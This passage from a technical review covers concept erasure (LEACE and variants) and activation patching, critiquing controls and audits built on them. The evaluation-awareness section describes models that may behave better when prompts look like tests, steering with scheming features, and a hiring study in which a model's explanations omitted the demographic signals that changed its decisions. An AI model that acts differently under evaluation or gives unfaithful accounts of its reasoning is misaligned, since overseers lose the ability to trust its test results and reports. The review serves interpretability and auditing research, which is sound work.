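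The table reports performance in AUROC for RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest radiographs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 0.5. In the first two rows, the probe for each split of the data is whichever of a linear and a nonlinear probe performed better on validation data.

| Prediction | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
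|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the activation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear probe only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The activations edited with LEACE pass two standard checks. A linear probe for the tube, trained and tested on the fitting data, scores exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. The best attack on new images reaches 0.804, which is below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But a probe that also receives the diagnosis can still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771.

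Most of this remaining information is nonlinear, which neither eraser is meant to remove. The part that the theorem predicts is smaller. To isolate it, the researchers fitted the erasers to the same images that the linear probe classified, which rules out estimation error. After LEACE, the probe scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, it scored 0.502 and 0.483, which is close to chance.

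LEACE lowered a linear probe's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung by 0.176, compared with 0.042 for TC-LEACE. About 73% of the loss under LEACE came from pairs of images that differed in both diagnosis and tube status. A nonlinear probe's AUROC fell by only 0.021, so most of the task information remained in a form the linear probe couldn't use. This gives little reassurance about amnesic patching, because the researchers trained both probes on the edited activations, whereas amnesic patching leaves the network's later layers unchanged.

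TC-LEACE also had too few examples of one class to estimate its direction reliably in 768 dimensions. Only 170 images show a tube without a collapsed lung, and about 100 of them were available each time the researchers fitted the eraser. The unreliable estimate probably explains why the linear probe did slightly better on new images after TC-LEACE than after LEACE.

The second dataset, CelebA, contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. The researchers tested 85 pairs of attributes with four image models, treating one attribute as the task and the other as the concept. After LEACE, the concept was still detectable within task classes, with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900 depending on the model. Most of the remaining signal was again nonlinear. For the model CLIP, a linear probe that knew the task label averaged 0.579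 across all pairs and 0.619 across the most strongly associated third.

TC-LEACE helped mainly in that third, where it reduced the loss on image pairs that differed in both attributes by about two-thirds. In the least associated third, this loss was slightly larger with TC-LEACE than with LEACE, probably because TC-LEACE removes up to two directions instead of one. Across all 85 attribute pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

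An experimenter can estimate the damage before erasing anything. He and colleagues used the unedited activations to predict a retrained linear probe's loss on these image pairs. The average prediction error on CelebA was about 0.003. On the radiographs, they predicted a loss of 0.146 and measured 0.128.

### Preserving covariance is not the same as preserving behaviour

SPLINCE and LEACE lead to the same predictions if a linear classifier is retrained without regularisation after the edit. Holstege and colleagues prove that this holds for any two projections that remove the same directions, because an invertible linear map connects their outputs. The choice between SPLINCE and LEACE matters when the later layers stay fixed, as in amnesic patching.

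They tested this case by editing the last layer of three Llama models without retraining. The models had to continue sentences about professions, such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had two scores, one for how strongly people stereotype it as male and one for how strongly the word itself indicates a man, as "waiter" does. They aimed to erase the stereotype but keep the factual gender. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

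| Model | Stereotype: unedited | LEACE | SPLINCE | Fact: unedited | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminate the effect of the stereotype. SPLINCE leaves a stronger effect of factual gender than LEACE in all three models, which is an advantage if the aim is a less biased model. But an amnesic test requires everything except the target to stay unchanged. By that standard, SPLINCE does better on Llama 3 8B, but LEACE does better on the two Llama 2 models, where SPLINCE makes the effect of factual gender over 50% stronger than it was originally.

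SPLINCE prioritizes preserving the covariance over keeping the edit small, and Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in middle layers. The experimenter also has to decide in advance which information to protect.

### Values the network rarely receives

Erasure can do harm even when the concept is irrelevant to the task. After LEACE, a linear measurement that used to distinguish the classes equals its mean for every input. For a two-valued concept, this mean may lie between two clusters, where the unedited network rarely or never produces activations.

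Suppose an activation is +3 for positive reviews and −3 for negative ones, with both equally common. One ReLU neuron receives $x$ and another receives $-x$, so their outputs always sum to 3. The later layers use this sum as a constant and don't use the sentiment. LEACE sets every activation to 0, so the sum also falls to 0. This may change the output on every input, even though changing +3 to −3 would have no effect.

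If 90% of the reviews are positive, the mean is 2.4. LEACE then moves positive reviews by only 0.6 but moves negative reviews by 5.4, which puts them close to the usual value for positive reviews. For the minority class, the edit is more like a patch that switches the concept than an erasure. An experimenter should therefore report the change in behaviour separately for each class.

Oracle LEACE, which uses the label during the edit, solves only part of this problem. Suppose the class means are 3 and −3 and each activation is 1 above or below its class mean, so positive reviews lie at 2 or 4 and negative ones at −2 or −4. LEACE sets all of them to 0, while Oracle LEACE subtracts each class's mean and returns −1 or 1. This preserves the variation within each class, but no ordinary input produces either value. If the class means were 0.5 and −0.5, the classes would overlap, and −1 and 1 would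 lie within the range of ordinary activations.

Oracle LEACE can leave traces that nonlinear predictors pick up, which also matters in practice. He and colleagues tested orthogonalisation on the radiographs, which for a single two-valued concept makes the same edit as Oracle LEACE up to a constant. Orthogonalisation raised a nonlinear probe's AUROC for the chest tube within diagnosis classes from 0.877 to 0.944.

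Another option is to replace the erased measurement with its value from a randomly chosen input, which amounts to directional patching with a random source. In the first example, every activation would then be +3 or −3 regardless of the review, and the sum of the two neurons would stay at 3. This avoids the midpoint, but the new value may still be unusual given the rest of the activation.

### Choosing a control

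The usual control deletes as many random directions as the eraser removes, but it often changes the activation much less than the erasure does. In a 768-dimensional activation, a random direction contains on average 1/768, or 0.13%, of the total variance. If LEACE removes one direction and its mean squared change is 5% of the total variance, its edit is about 38 times as large as the control's. The random controls that barely affected BERT in Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiments therefore don't show that an edit as large as LEACE's would be harmless.

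Deleting about 38 random directions instead of one can match the size of the edit, but the change along each direction is small. Deleting a single high-variance direction is a closer match, though that direction may contain other information the network needs.

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, used random erasure matched for size as a control for LEACE in BERT. Billa erased negation, sentiment or entailment at each layer and measured how much this reduced the distance between pairs of sentences that differed in the concept. Erasing negation reduced the distance by 3.2% at layer 3 and by 9.9% at layer 11. The random control changed it by at most 0.3% at the four layers reported, so the size of the edit can't explain the effect. But LEACE removes a direction that separates such pairs, so some reduction in distance is expected whether or not the network uses the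 concept.

Billa also used five behavioural tasks to check whether each erasure was specific to its concept, and 8 of 11 checks passed. One failed because BERT already got 96.3% of the items right, which left little room to detect a drop. In another, erasing negation improved performance on average across the deeper layers, but this average hid a drop in accuracy from 59% to 45.7% at layer 6.

Erasing an unrelated concept with LEACE is a more realistic control than a random edit. Like the main experiment, it moves activations to a mean between clusters and removes a direction along which real inputs differ. The control concept should have the same number of classes as the main concept and require an edit of similar size. It should also be useless for the network's task, since otherwise erasing it will do harm for the same reason as in the main experiment. Using several control concepts reduces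 the risk of relying on a poor one.

Pont and Garth provide a measure that can help with this choice. They define the interference of concept $i$ with concept $j$ as

$$1 - \frac{\text{recoverability of } j \text{ after erasing } i}{\text{recoverability of } j \text{ before}},$$

where recoverability is how much a probe's loss improves on that of a constant guess. If the task label takes the place of $j$, the measure shows how much of the task signal the erasure removes. For the surgeons and nurses, with a linear probe and squared error, erasing gender has an interference of 64% with profession. A good control concept would have an interference close to zero with both the task and the target concept.

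None of these controls detects the damage that comes from correlation, because random directions and unrelated concepts don't contain the task signal that LEACE removes along with the target. To detect it, Kumar and colleagues recommend applying the same erasure to a classifier that doesn't use the concept, for instance because all its training examples had the same concept value. If its performance still falls, the drop in the main experiment isn't good evidence that the network uses the concept. Training such a version of a large language model is rarely practical. An easier check is to fit LEACE once on the original data and once on data where the concept is balanced across task labels, and to see whether performance drops less with the balanced fit.

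## Reading the two tests together

A network may respond to patching but not to erasure at the same site, or the other way round. Together, the two results help show how the network uses the site.

### A network with two coordinates

Suppose a network reports whether a review is positive ($s = 1$) or negative ($s = -1$). Its activation has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and both equal $s$. The later layers turn the activation into a score, and the network answers "positive" if the score is above 0, "negative" if it is below 0, and gives no answer if it is 0. An experimenter tests only $a$. Patching copies $a$ from a review with the opposite sentiment, and erasure sets $a$ to its mean, 0.

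The table shows the score for a positive review, for five ways in which the later layers might compute it.

| Score | Unedited | $a$ patched | $a$ erased | Which test changes the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | both |
| $2a + b$ | 3 | −1 | 1 | patching only |
| $\lvert a\rvert\, b$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | erasure only |
| $a + 2b$ | 3 | 1 | 2 | neither |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | neither |

All five networks classify every unedited review correctly, and in all five a probe can read the sentiment perfectly from $a$.

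If the score is $2a + b$, patching $a$ flips the answer because $a$ outweighs $b$. Erasing $a$ leaves the answer unchanged because $b$ is a second copy of the sentiment. Someone who ran only the erasure test would wrongly conclude that the network ignores $a$.

If the score is $\lvert a\rvert\, b$, the later layers use only the size of $a$, which is the same for positive and negative reviews. Erasure sets $a$ to 0, which makes every score 0, so the erasure test would wrongly suggest that the network uses the sentiment in $a$. A useful check is to replace $a$ with its value from a randomly chosen review instead of with 0. The $\lvert a\rvert\, b$ network then makes no mistakes, while the $2a + b$ network gets half of the reviews wrong.

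The evidence that a network uses a concept is strongest when both tests change the answer, provided the controls rule out damage to other information and the inflated effects of trained directions. If neither test changes the answer, the network may ignore $a$, or $b$ may outweigh it. The score shows which, since patching lowers it from 3 to 1 in the $a + 2b$ network, where $b$ outweighs $a$, and leaves it unchanged in the last network, which ignores $a$.

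### Sufficiency and necessity

A successful patch shows, for prompts like those tested, that changing $a$ is enough to change the answer while the rest of the activation stays fixed. The result may not carry over to other prompts. In the $2a + b$ network, if a new prompt format makes $b$ three times as large, the score after patching is $-2 + 3 = 1$, and the answer no longer flips.

Whether a site is necessary also depends on the rest of the network. In the same network, erasing $a$ alone or $b$ alone leaves the answer intact, but erasing both destroys it. Either copy is enough, so an experimenter who tested one site at a time would find neither necessary.

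Testing sites jointly solves this problem, but the compute required grows quickly. A 16-token prompt in GPT-2 small has 192 sites, which form 18,336 pairs, and a concept could have more than two copies. Concept scrubbing instead erases the concept at every layer, which does more damage to the network.

A disagreement between the two tests also means little unless both use the same prompts and the same measure. For example, the direction in *Causal Tongue-Tie* couldn't flip yes/no answers, but deleting it reduced the KL divergence between the outputs for paired prompts by 96.3%. One prompt in each pair asked whether one thing causes another, and the other asked whether the reverse is true.

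This looks like the $\lvert a\rvert\, b$ network, but a change in probabilities can alter the divergence without altering any answers. The paired activations also differed most along that direction, so deleting it was bound to make them more alike. LEACE reduced the divergence by only 21.6%.

### When later layers undo an edit

A backup can also be inactive until something goes wrong. Suppose the score is

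$$a + (1 - \lvert a\rvert)\,b.$$

In an unedited run, $\lvert a\rvert$ is 1, so the second term is 0 and $b$ does not affect the score. If the experimenter erases $a$, the second term becomes $b$ and restores the original score. Interpretability researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair or the Hydra effect.

Patching $a$ flips the answer and erasing $a$ doesn't change it, as in the $2a + b$ network. To tell the two networks apart, an experimenter can keep the contribution from $b$ at its value in the unedited run and erase $a$ again. The score is now 0 in the network that compensates, but still 1 in the network with a permanent second copy. Fixing the later parts measures what $a$ contributes directly, whereas letting them respond measures how much the network depends on $a$. A report should give both measurements if they differ.

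The second copy may also be at another token position, such as the second "movie" in the film reviews given to GPT-2 small. If an experimenter erases sentiment at the final position in an early layer, later attention heads can copy it back from earlier positions. Freezing the attention weights doesn't prevent this, because the heads still copy whatever those positions contain. The experimenter has to erase the concept there too.

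Even after a concept is erased, a later layer may be able to compute it again from other information. A model could work out a word's part of speech from its neighbours, even if no explicit copy remains. Elazar and colleagues found that probes recovered part of speech after an early erasure, which either a surviving copy or recomputation could explain.

Later layers can also change the effect of a patch. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study of steering which language a model responds in, warns that these layers can amplify, rotate or weaken an edit. A weak patching effect at an early layer may therefore mean that the network overwrote the new value before using it.

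### Where an edit works and where information is stored

A map of patching effects across layers and positions shows only where changing the activation changes the output, though researchers often use it to say where a network stores a concept. If layer 3 computes the sentiment and layer 9 reads it from the residual stream, a patch at the same position has the same effect anywhere between them, even though the intermediate layers neither compute nor use the sentiment. A whole-state patch may change the output even before layer 3, because it copies the information layer 3 uses to compute the sentiment.

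In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether such maps predict where editing a model's weights will work. They used causal tracing, a form of whole-state patching, on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added noise to the subject so that the model no longer gave the correct answer. They then restored the original outputs of five adjacent MLP layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

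Next, they used ROME, a method that rewrites one MLP layer's weights, to make the model give a false answer. If tracing finds the place to edit, the edit should succeed most where restoration had the largest effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between restoration effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

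These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. At every tested layer except the last, it achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and adding the tracing results still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more.

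Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact builds up gradually across layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They see tracing and editing as ways to answer different questions. They don't conclude that tracing is useless, since it had already drawn attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average.

Later studies have found that the relation between tracing effects and editing success depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing only from left to right. Across layers, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because editing Dream continued to work in later layers where tracing effects had declined. Two other ways of localising facts agreed with tracing in both models,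 so the choice of method doesn't explain the mismatch.

Even a highly effective edit may reveal little about where a concept is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They used probes to choose the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true from false answers. Adding the difference of means at these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit at random heads often had no noticeable effect, so the chosen heads seemed special.

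They then trained the edits to favour truthful answers. Edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the model's attention layers in full, but edits at random heads were often just as good. Editing a single head was also enough for five of the 24 heads chosen at random, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour. However, their single-head edits were not fully local. The trained edits wrote only through the selected heads, but the strength of each edit could depend on all the heads in the same layer. Still, anyone who trains an edit at a suspected site should also train one at random sites, because untrained edits at random sites are too weak a control.

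Researchers still lack a reliable rule for predicting when a localised edit will work. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of failures in language-model agents, confining edits to the layers with the largest causal effects helped in one model and hurt in another. A third model, OLMo-3, contradicted the researchers' original rule for predicting this, so they revised it to include depth. They speculated that an edit in the middle of a network leaves enough later layers to undo it. The original and revised rules made different predictions for a fourth model, Phi-4, and both were wrong. The researchers decided not to fit a third rule to the same few models.

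### Deleting, adding and replacing

Patching removes the old value of a concept and supplies a new one in one step. Separating these operations can show which of them changes the output. They can't be separated in the two-coordinate network, where positive and negative are opposite ends of one line. Subtracting 1 from $a = 1$ gives 0, so adding a unit of "negative" is the same edit as deleting "positive".

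*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* avoids this problem by pairing prompts whose intermediate concepts have separate directions. In one prompt, the model should infer "black hole" before answering "event horizon". The researchers replaced each prompt's concept with its partner's, and also tried deleting the original concept and adding the partner's separately. They checked which answers were among the model's top ten predictions.

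The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B over 2,400 trials, in percent. A clean swap means that the partner's answer was in the top ten and the original answer was not.

| Edit | Partner's answer in top ten | Original answer in top ten | Clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and add | 45.5 | 17.2 | 38.2 |
| Add only | 39.6 | 38.7 | 22.2 |
| Delete only | 4.0 | 33.1 | 1.7 |
| Add a random direction | 3.6 | 89.6 | 1.6 |

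Deleting the original concept suppressed the original answer but almost never produced the partner's. This matches what an erasure test can show, although the deletion removed only one direction for the concept and didn't guarantee linear guardedness. Adding the new concept produced the partner's answer about as often as full replacement did, and pushed the original answer out of the top ten in many trials. Full replacement gave the most clean swaps in all five models, but in Llama-3.3-70B adding alone did nearly as well (54.9% against 59.0%).

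Producing the new answer is stronger evidence than losing the old one, because general damage is unlikely to produce the specific answer to another prompt. The random control adds a random direction but doesn't delete one, so it supports the addition result better than the deletion result. Trials in which the new answer doesn't replace the old one are harder to interpret, because the model may not have inferred the intermediate concept or the derived direction may have been poor.

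### Why counting erased directions doesn't measure spread

INLP often needs dozens or hundreds of rounds to erase a concept. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that this count can change even when the information in the activations stays the same, so the count doesn't establish how many directions the network spreads the concept over.

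INLP needed two rounds in the worked example for LEACE, where the activation is $(s + t,\; t)$. If the activation is $(s, t)$ instead, a regression classifier has weights along $(1, 0)$. Deleting this direction leaves $(0, t)$, so INLP stops after one round.

The two activations contain the same information, because subtracting the second entry of $(s + t,\; t)$ from the first turns it into $(s, t)$. A network could switch from one form to the other and keep the same outputs by adjusting its next weight matrix. The number of rounds is therefore not a coordinate-independent measure of how the network represents or uses the concept.

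The difference can be much larger than one round. Jin and colleagues simulated eight-dimensional activations in which removing two dimensions is enough to erase the concept. Deleting one direction at a time took two rounds when they only rotated the coordinates. When they also stretched the coordinates, it took eight rounds in all 200 cases, which deleted the entire activation. Whitening the activations first brought the count back to two every time.

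They also tested a practical version, with trained probes and a fixed accuracy threshold for stopping. The target was an angle, and each round could remove two directions. With 4,000 examples, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs on the original coordinates. On mixed coordinates, it took three to eight rounds, with eight being the limit.

A low count can mislead too. In the two-coordinate network, the activation is always $(s, s)$, so deleting the single direction $(1, 1)$ removes both copies. LEACE removes at most one direction for any two-valued concept, however many copies the network has. The count is still useful for choosing the size of a random-subspace control, but it does not measure how many places would have to change to alter the network's behaviour.

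### What an erasure test leaves open

Causal abstraction makes precise what the two tests can show about how a network uses a concept. It tests whether interventions on the network and on a simpler causal model, made of a few variables, have matching effects. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues show that the simple model for an erasure test needs only three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records whether the experimenter has erased the concept. The model gives the network's ordinary output unless the switch is on, in which case it gives the degraded output that the experimenter expects without the concept.

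None of these variables stands for the concept's value, so the model can represent the claim that removing sentiment lowers performance, but not that positive and negative sentiment lead to different answers. Geiger and colleagues write that such studies try to determine whether a network uses a concept and don't describe how it does.

The networks with scores $a$ and $\lvert a\rvert\, b$ illustrate the gap. Both classify every review correctly before the experimenter erases $a$, and neither gives an answer afterward. The same three-variable model fits both perfectly, although only the first takes the sentiment from $a$.

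A patching test requires a model with a variable for the sentiment itself. If that variable corresponds to $a$, copying $a$ from a negative review should turn a positive answer negative. This happens in the first network but not in the second, where the sentiment variable corresponds to $b$ and patching $b$ flips the answer.

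## What audits built on these tests have found

An auditor wants to know whether a model's decisions depend on something they shouldn't, such as an applicant's race or signs in the prompt that someone is testing the model. A probe only shows where the model encodes this information, not whether its decisions depend on it. For example, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) scores models by how well a linear probe separates test prompts from prompts in ordinary use, but a model with a high score may still behave the same way on both.

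Auditors can test for the use of some attributes by changing the input. For example, they can swap the name on a résumé to test whether the model's output depends on race, which doesn't require access to activations. Interventions inside the model are more useful when the cues are hard to list in advance, or when removing them from the prompt would also change the task.

Such an audit can report a dependence that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Two of the studies below used LEACE, one on political refusals and one on simulated medical posts. The studies on hiring and brain recordings, and a second study of political content, used simpler projections.

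### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They varied only the signs of race (Black or White) and gender on each résumé, and instructed the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by at most about 2 percentage points in four open models. Adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture raised the gap to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B. The largest gap across all models and settings was 12 points, and the bias consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

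The models' stated reasons did not reflect the effect of demographic signals on their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the four open models. At each layer, they took the difference between the two groups' mean activations, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to a unit vector $u$. They did this for race and for gender. At every layer and token position, they moved the activation $v$ to a neutral position along each direction:

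$$v' = v - (u^\top v - b)\,u,$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' mean positions along $u$. They had first tried setting the position to zero, but this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

After the edit, the gap was usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by less than half a point in Mistral Small and Gemma-2 27B, by 1.1 points in Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B.

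The best evidence that the directions represent race comes from a test in which the researchers anonymised the résumés and added membership of a university's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, signalled a Black applicant, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. The models again favoured the Black applicants, and the same edit removed most of the gap. The edit's directions came from a separate set of synthetic decision scenarios, so it can't have worked only by blocking particular names or colleges.

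This edit doesn't guarantee linear guardedness. Suppose the group means differ by $(2, 2)$ and the two entries have standard deviations of 2 and 1. Then $u$ is $(1, 2)/\sqrt{5}$, and the edit leaves a difference of $(0.8, -0.4)$, which a linear probe could use, whereas LEACE would leave no difference. The edit can be said to reduce bias in these decisions without full erasure, but claiming that the edited model no longer represents race linearly would require it.

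The main results include no random-direction control. Editing every layer and token could narrow the gap by making decisions less sensitive to the résumé in general, and the effect would then be wrongly attributed to the race direction. Mean acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points in settings without bias, but a stable average doesn't show that the model still distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones.

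The average gap can also be zero even when race affects individual decisions. This happens if race changes the decision in favour of Black applicants on some résumés and in favour of White applicants on equally many others. Counting the pairs of résumés in which the decision changes would reveal this.

### Political content and refusals

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to test whether language models refuse requests because the requests are political. Their dataset contains 3,600 prompts, half based on censored tweets and half on questions that are sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. They fitted LEACE to 150 of these prompts and 150 prompts about non-political taboo subjects.

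They also tried masking the political intent in the text by asking only whether the model could answer questions about the prompt's topics. GPT-4o classified the responses as complete refusals, partial refusals, answers or failures (irrelevant or nonsensical responses). The table gives complete refusals as a share of all responses except failures.

| Model | Original prompts | Intent masked in the text | Politics erased with LEACE |
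|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.06% | 26.74% | 14.89% |
| OLMo 7B | 20.95% | 2.17% | 9.36% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 8B is very sensitive to political context. Its refusal rate fell by 48 points after LEACE, but the drop is hard to interpret because the rate leaves out failed responses. On the masked prompts, 87% of Llama's responses were failures, so the refusal rate of 26.74% describes only the other 13%. The researchers don't report the share of failures after LEACE for either model. If the edit turned many refusals into nonsense, the refusal rate would fall even if the model answered no more requests than before. This is a realistic concern because LlamaGuard 3, a safety model they edited the same way, produced only failures.

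The choice of prompts could also cause a false alarm. If Llama refused the political prompts more often than the taboo ones, the difference between their means would include information about refusal, and LEACE would remove some of that information. Fitting LEACE to sets with equal refusal rates would address this. The study also reports no random-subspace control and doesn't name the layer it edited.

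The evidence that the erasure worked is weak. A classifier's accuracy at identifying political prompts fell from 100% before the edit to 46.33% in OLMo and 35% in Llama. However, the researchers appear to have reused the original classifier, whereas a proper check trains a new one. On the full dataset, the classifier's accuracy after erasure was 1.1% for OLMo. Every prompt in that dataset is political, so this shows only that the classifier labelled nearly all of them non-political.

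PromptGuard, another safety model, rated 95.86% of the prompts malicious before the edit and 95.72% after it. Yadav and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is resilient and insensitive to politics. This could be false reassurance, because the erasure may have failed and there is no probe result for PromptGuard to check whether it did.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) studies a similar question with better controls. The researchers computed a direction from the difference in mean activations between 24 prompts that are sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 24 control prompts. They removed the components it shared with abilities such as mathematics and coding, then ablated it in four models. For comparison, they ablated sentiment, formality and random directions at six layers per model. They also repeated the experiment with separate sets of prompts for selection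 and evaluation. These steps guard against general damage and against choosing a site that worked by luck, although 24 prompts per group is a small sample for estimating a direction.

### Features of brain recordings

Clinicians read electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, by looking for features such as the strength of particular brain waves. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tests whether three neural networks use each of 63 such features. The networks were trained on large collections of unlabelled recordings and then given a classifier for each of five tasks, including detecting depression, detecting seizures and identifying sleep stages. This gives 945 combinations of network, task and feature.

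For each combination, the researchers trained linear probes at all 12 layers and erased the feature at the layer where the probe did best on validation data. Their edit is essentially spectral attribute removal, which deletes the directions that covary with the feature but lacks LEACE's whitening. They call a feature "representation-causal" if it meets four conditions:

1. On validation data, a probe predicts the feature well enough, and better than probes trained on shuffled or random targets do.
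2. Task performance falls after erasure, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop lies above zero on test data.
3. The drop remains significant after correction for testing 63 features.
4. The drop is larger than after deleting a random subspace.

Of the 945 combinations, 648 (68.6%) met all four conditions, 199 passed only the probe test, and 98 failed it. The researchers conclude that the networks use most of the features clinicians defined, but overlap between the features could have caused many false positives. For example, the features include the logarithms of theta-wave and alpha-wave strength and the logarithm of their ratio, which is the difference between the first two. A network that used only the ratio would probably do worse if any of the three were erased. For the LaBraM network on seizure detection, all 63 features passed, which suggests that the test hardly distinguishes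 between them.

To compare families of features, the researchers grouped features that had a correlation of at least 0.8 with each other and counted only the strongest in each group. This didn't change the verdict on any single feature. Correlation between a feature and the diagnosis could also cause false alarms.

The conditions are fairly lenient. The random subspace used as a control has as many dimensions as the feature has columns, which can differ from the number of directions the real edit deletes. Any effect larger than the control's is enough. The researchers trained new probes after each erasure, but a feature can count as causal even if the new probe still finds it.

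Some edits may have disabled the classifier altogether. Erasing different features from LaBraM reduced its macro-F1 on one seizure task from 0.700 to about 0.171 in several cases. Macro-F1 is the average of each class's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false detections. If each edit made the network give the same answer for every recording, the drops would be nearly identical, as they were here.

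The statistics could also give false reassurance. With 128 bootstrap resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/129, or 0.0078. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction accepts $k$ of 63 features only if the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/63$. This limit is 0.0071 for nine features and 0.0079 for ten, so no feature can pass unless at least ten do. The test would therefore miss a network's reliance on a single feature. The resampling also treats recordings from the same patient as independent, which can make the confidence intervals too narrow.

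The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the features that had passed. On average, it recovered 79.3% of the networks' advantage over a classifier trained on random numbers. This shows that the features are informative, but not that the networks use them. For the CSBrain network on seizure detection, the 42 features that passed gave an AUROC of 0.817, while the strengths of five frequency bands alone gave 0.881.

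### Evaluation awareness

If a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines it in open models with probes and steering. Across 35 models, the best probe reached an AUROC of up to 0.86, and the best layer for probing was typically slightly before the middle of the network. Changing the models' behaviour, however, took strong steering at several layers. An auditor who made a small edit only at the best layer for probing could wrongly conclude that behaviour doesn't depend on evaluation awareness.

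Strong steering carries the opposite risk. If an auditor steers a model away from "this is a test" and it then complies with more harmful requests, the model may be treating the prompts as ordinary use, or the steering vector may overlap with a direction for refusal. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a simultaneous change in evaluation awareness and safety behaviour doesn't show which explanation is correct.

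Unrelated directions can also produce similar effects. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b with features for scheming increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. An auditor who had tried only the scheming features might have inferred a special link between scheming and recognising a test.

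A directional patch would avoid some of these problems. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts, and each pair presents the same task once as a test and once as ordinary use. An experimenter could copy the activation's position along the test direction from one version to the other, so the patched position would be one that occurs in a real run. The patch would still copy any information about refusal that lies along the same direction, so the experimenter would need to patch a refusal direction separately for comparison.

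*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses ablation to study another behaviour, an unusual response mode it labels "derailing", and includes a useful control. The researchers split their items into halves and tested on each half a direction fitted on the other. Ablating the fitted direction reduced derailed responses from 21 to 9 of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating random directions as a control left 19 and 23. The two fitted directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result doesn't depend on one particular selection of items.

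All 12 changes in the first test went the same way. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 2,048. The random edits did have an effect, changing the text of 42 of the 50 responses in one test and 44 in the other. But the fitted directions changed all 50 in both tests, which suggests that they made larger edits. Random edits of the same size would better test whether the difference comes from the choice of direction.

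### Comparing LEACE with known effects

In most audits, nobody knows the true effect of a concept on the model, so it is hard to tell how accurate an estimate from erasure is. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark where this effect is known. They wrote causal models for medical posts, personal statements from job applicants and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. GPT-4o then turned the concept values into text.

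For a medical post, the causal model starts with a disease, which determines the symptoms. To produce a counterfactual, the researchers change one symptom and keep all random influences fixed, including the writer's background and the structure of the post. They then update any other concepts that depend on that symptom, and GPT-4o writes the post again. The difference between a model's predictions for the two posts is the reference effect.

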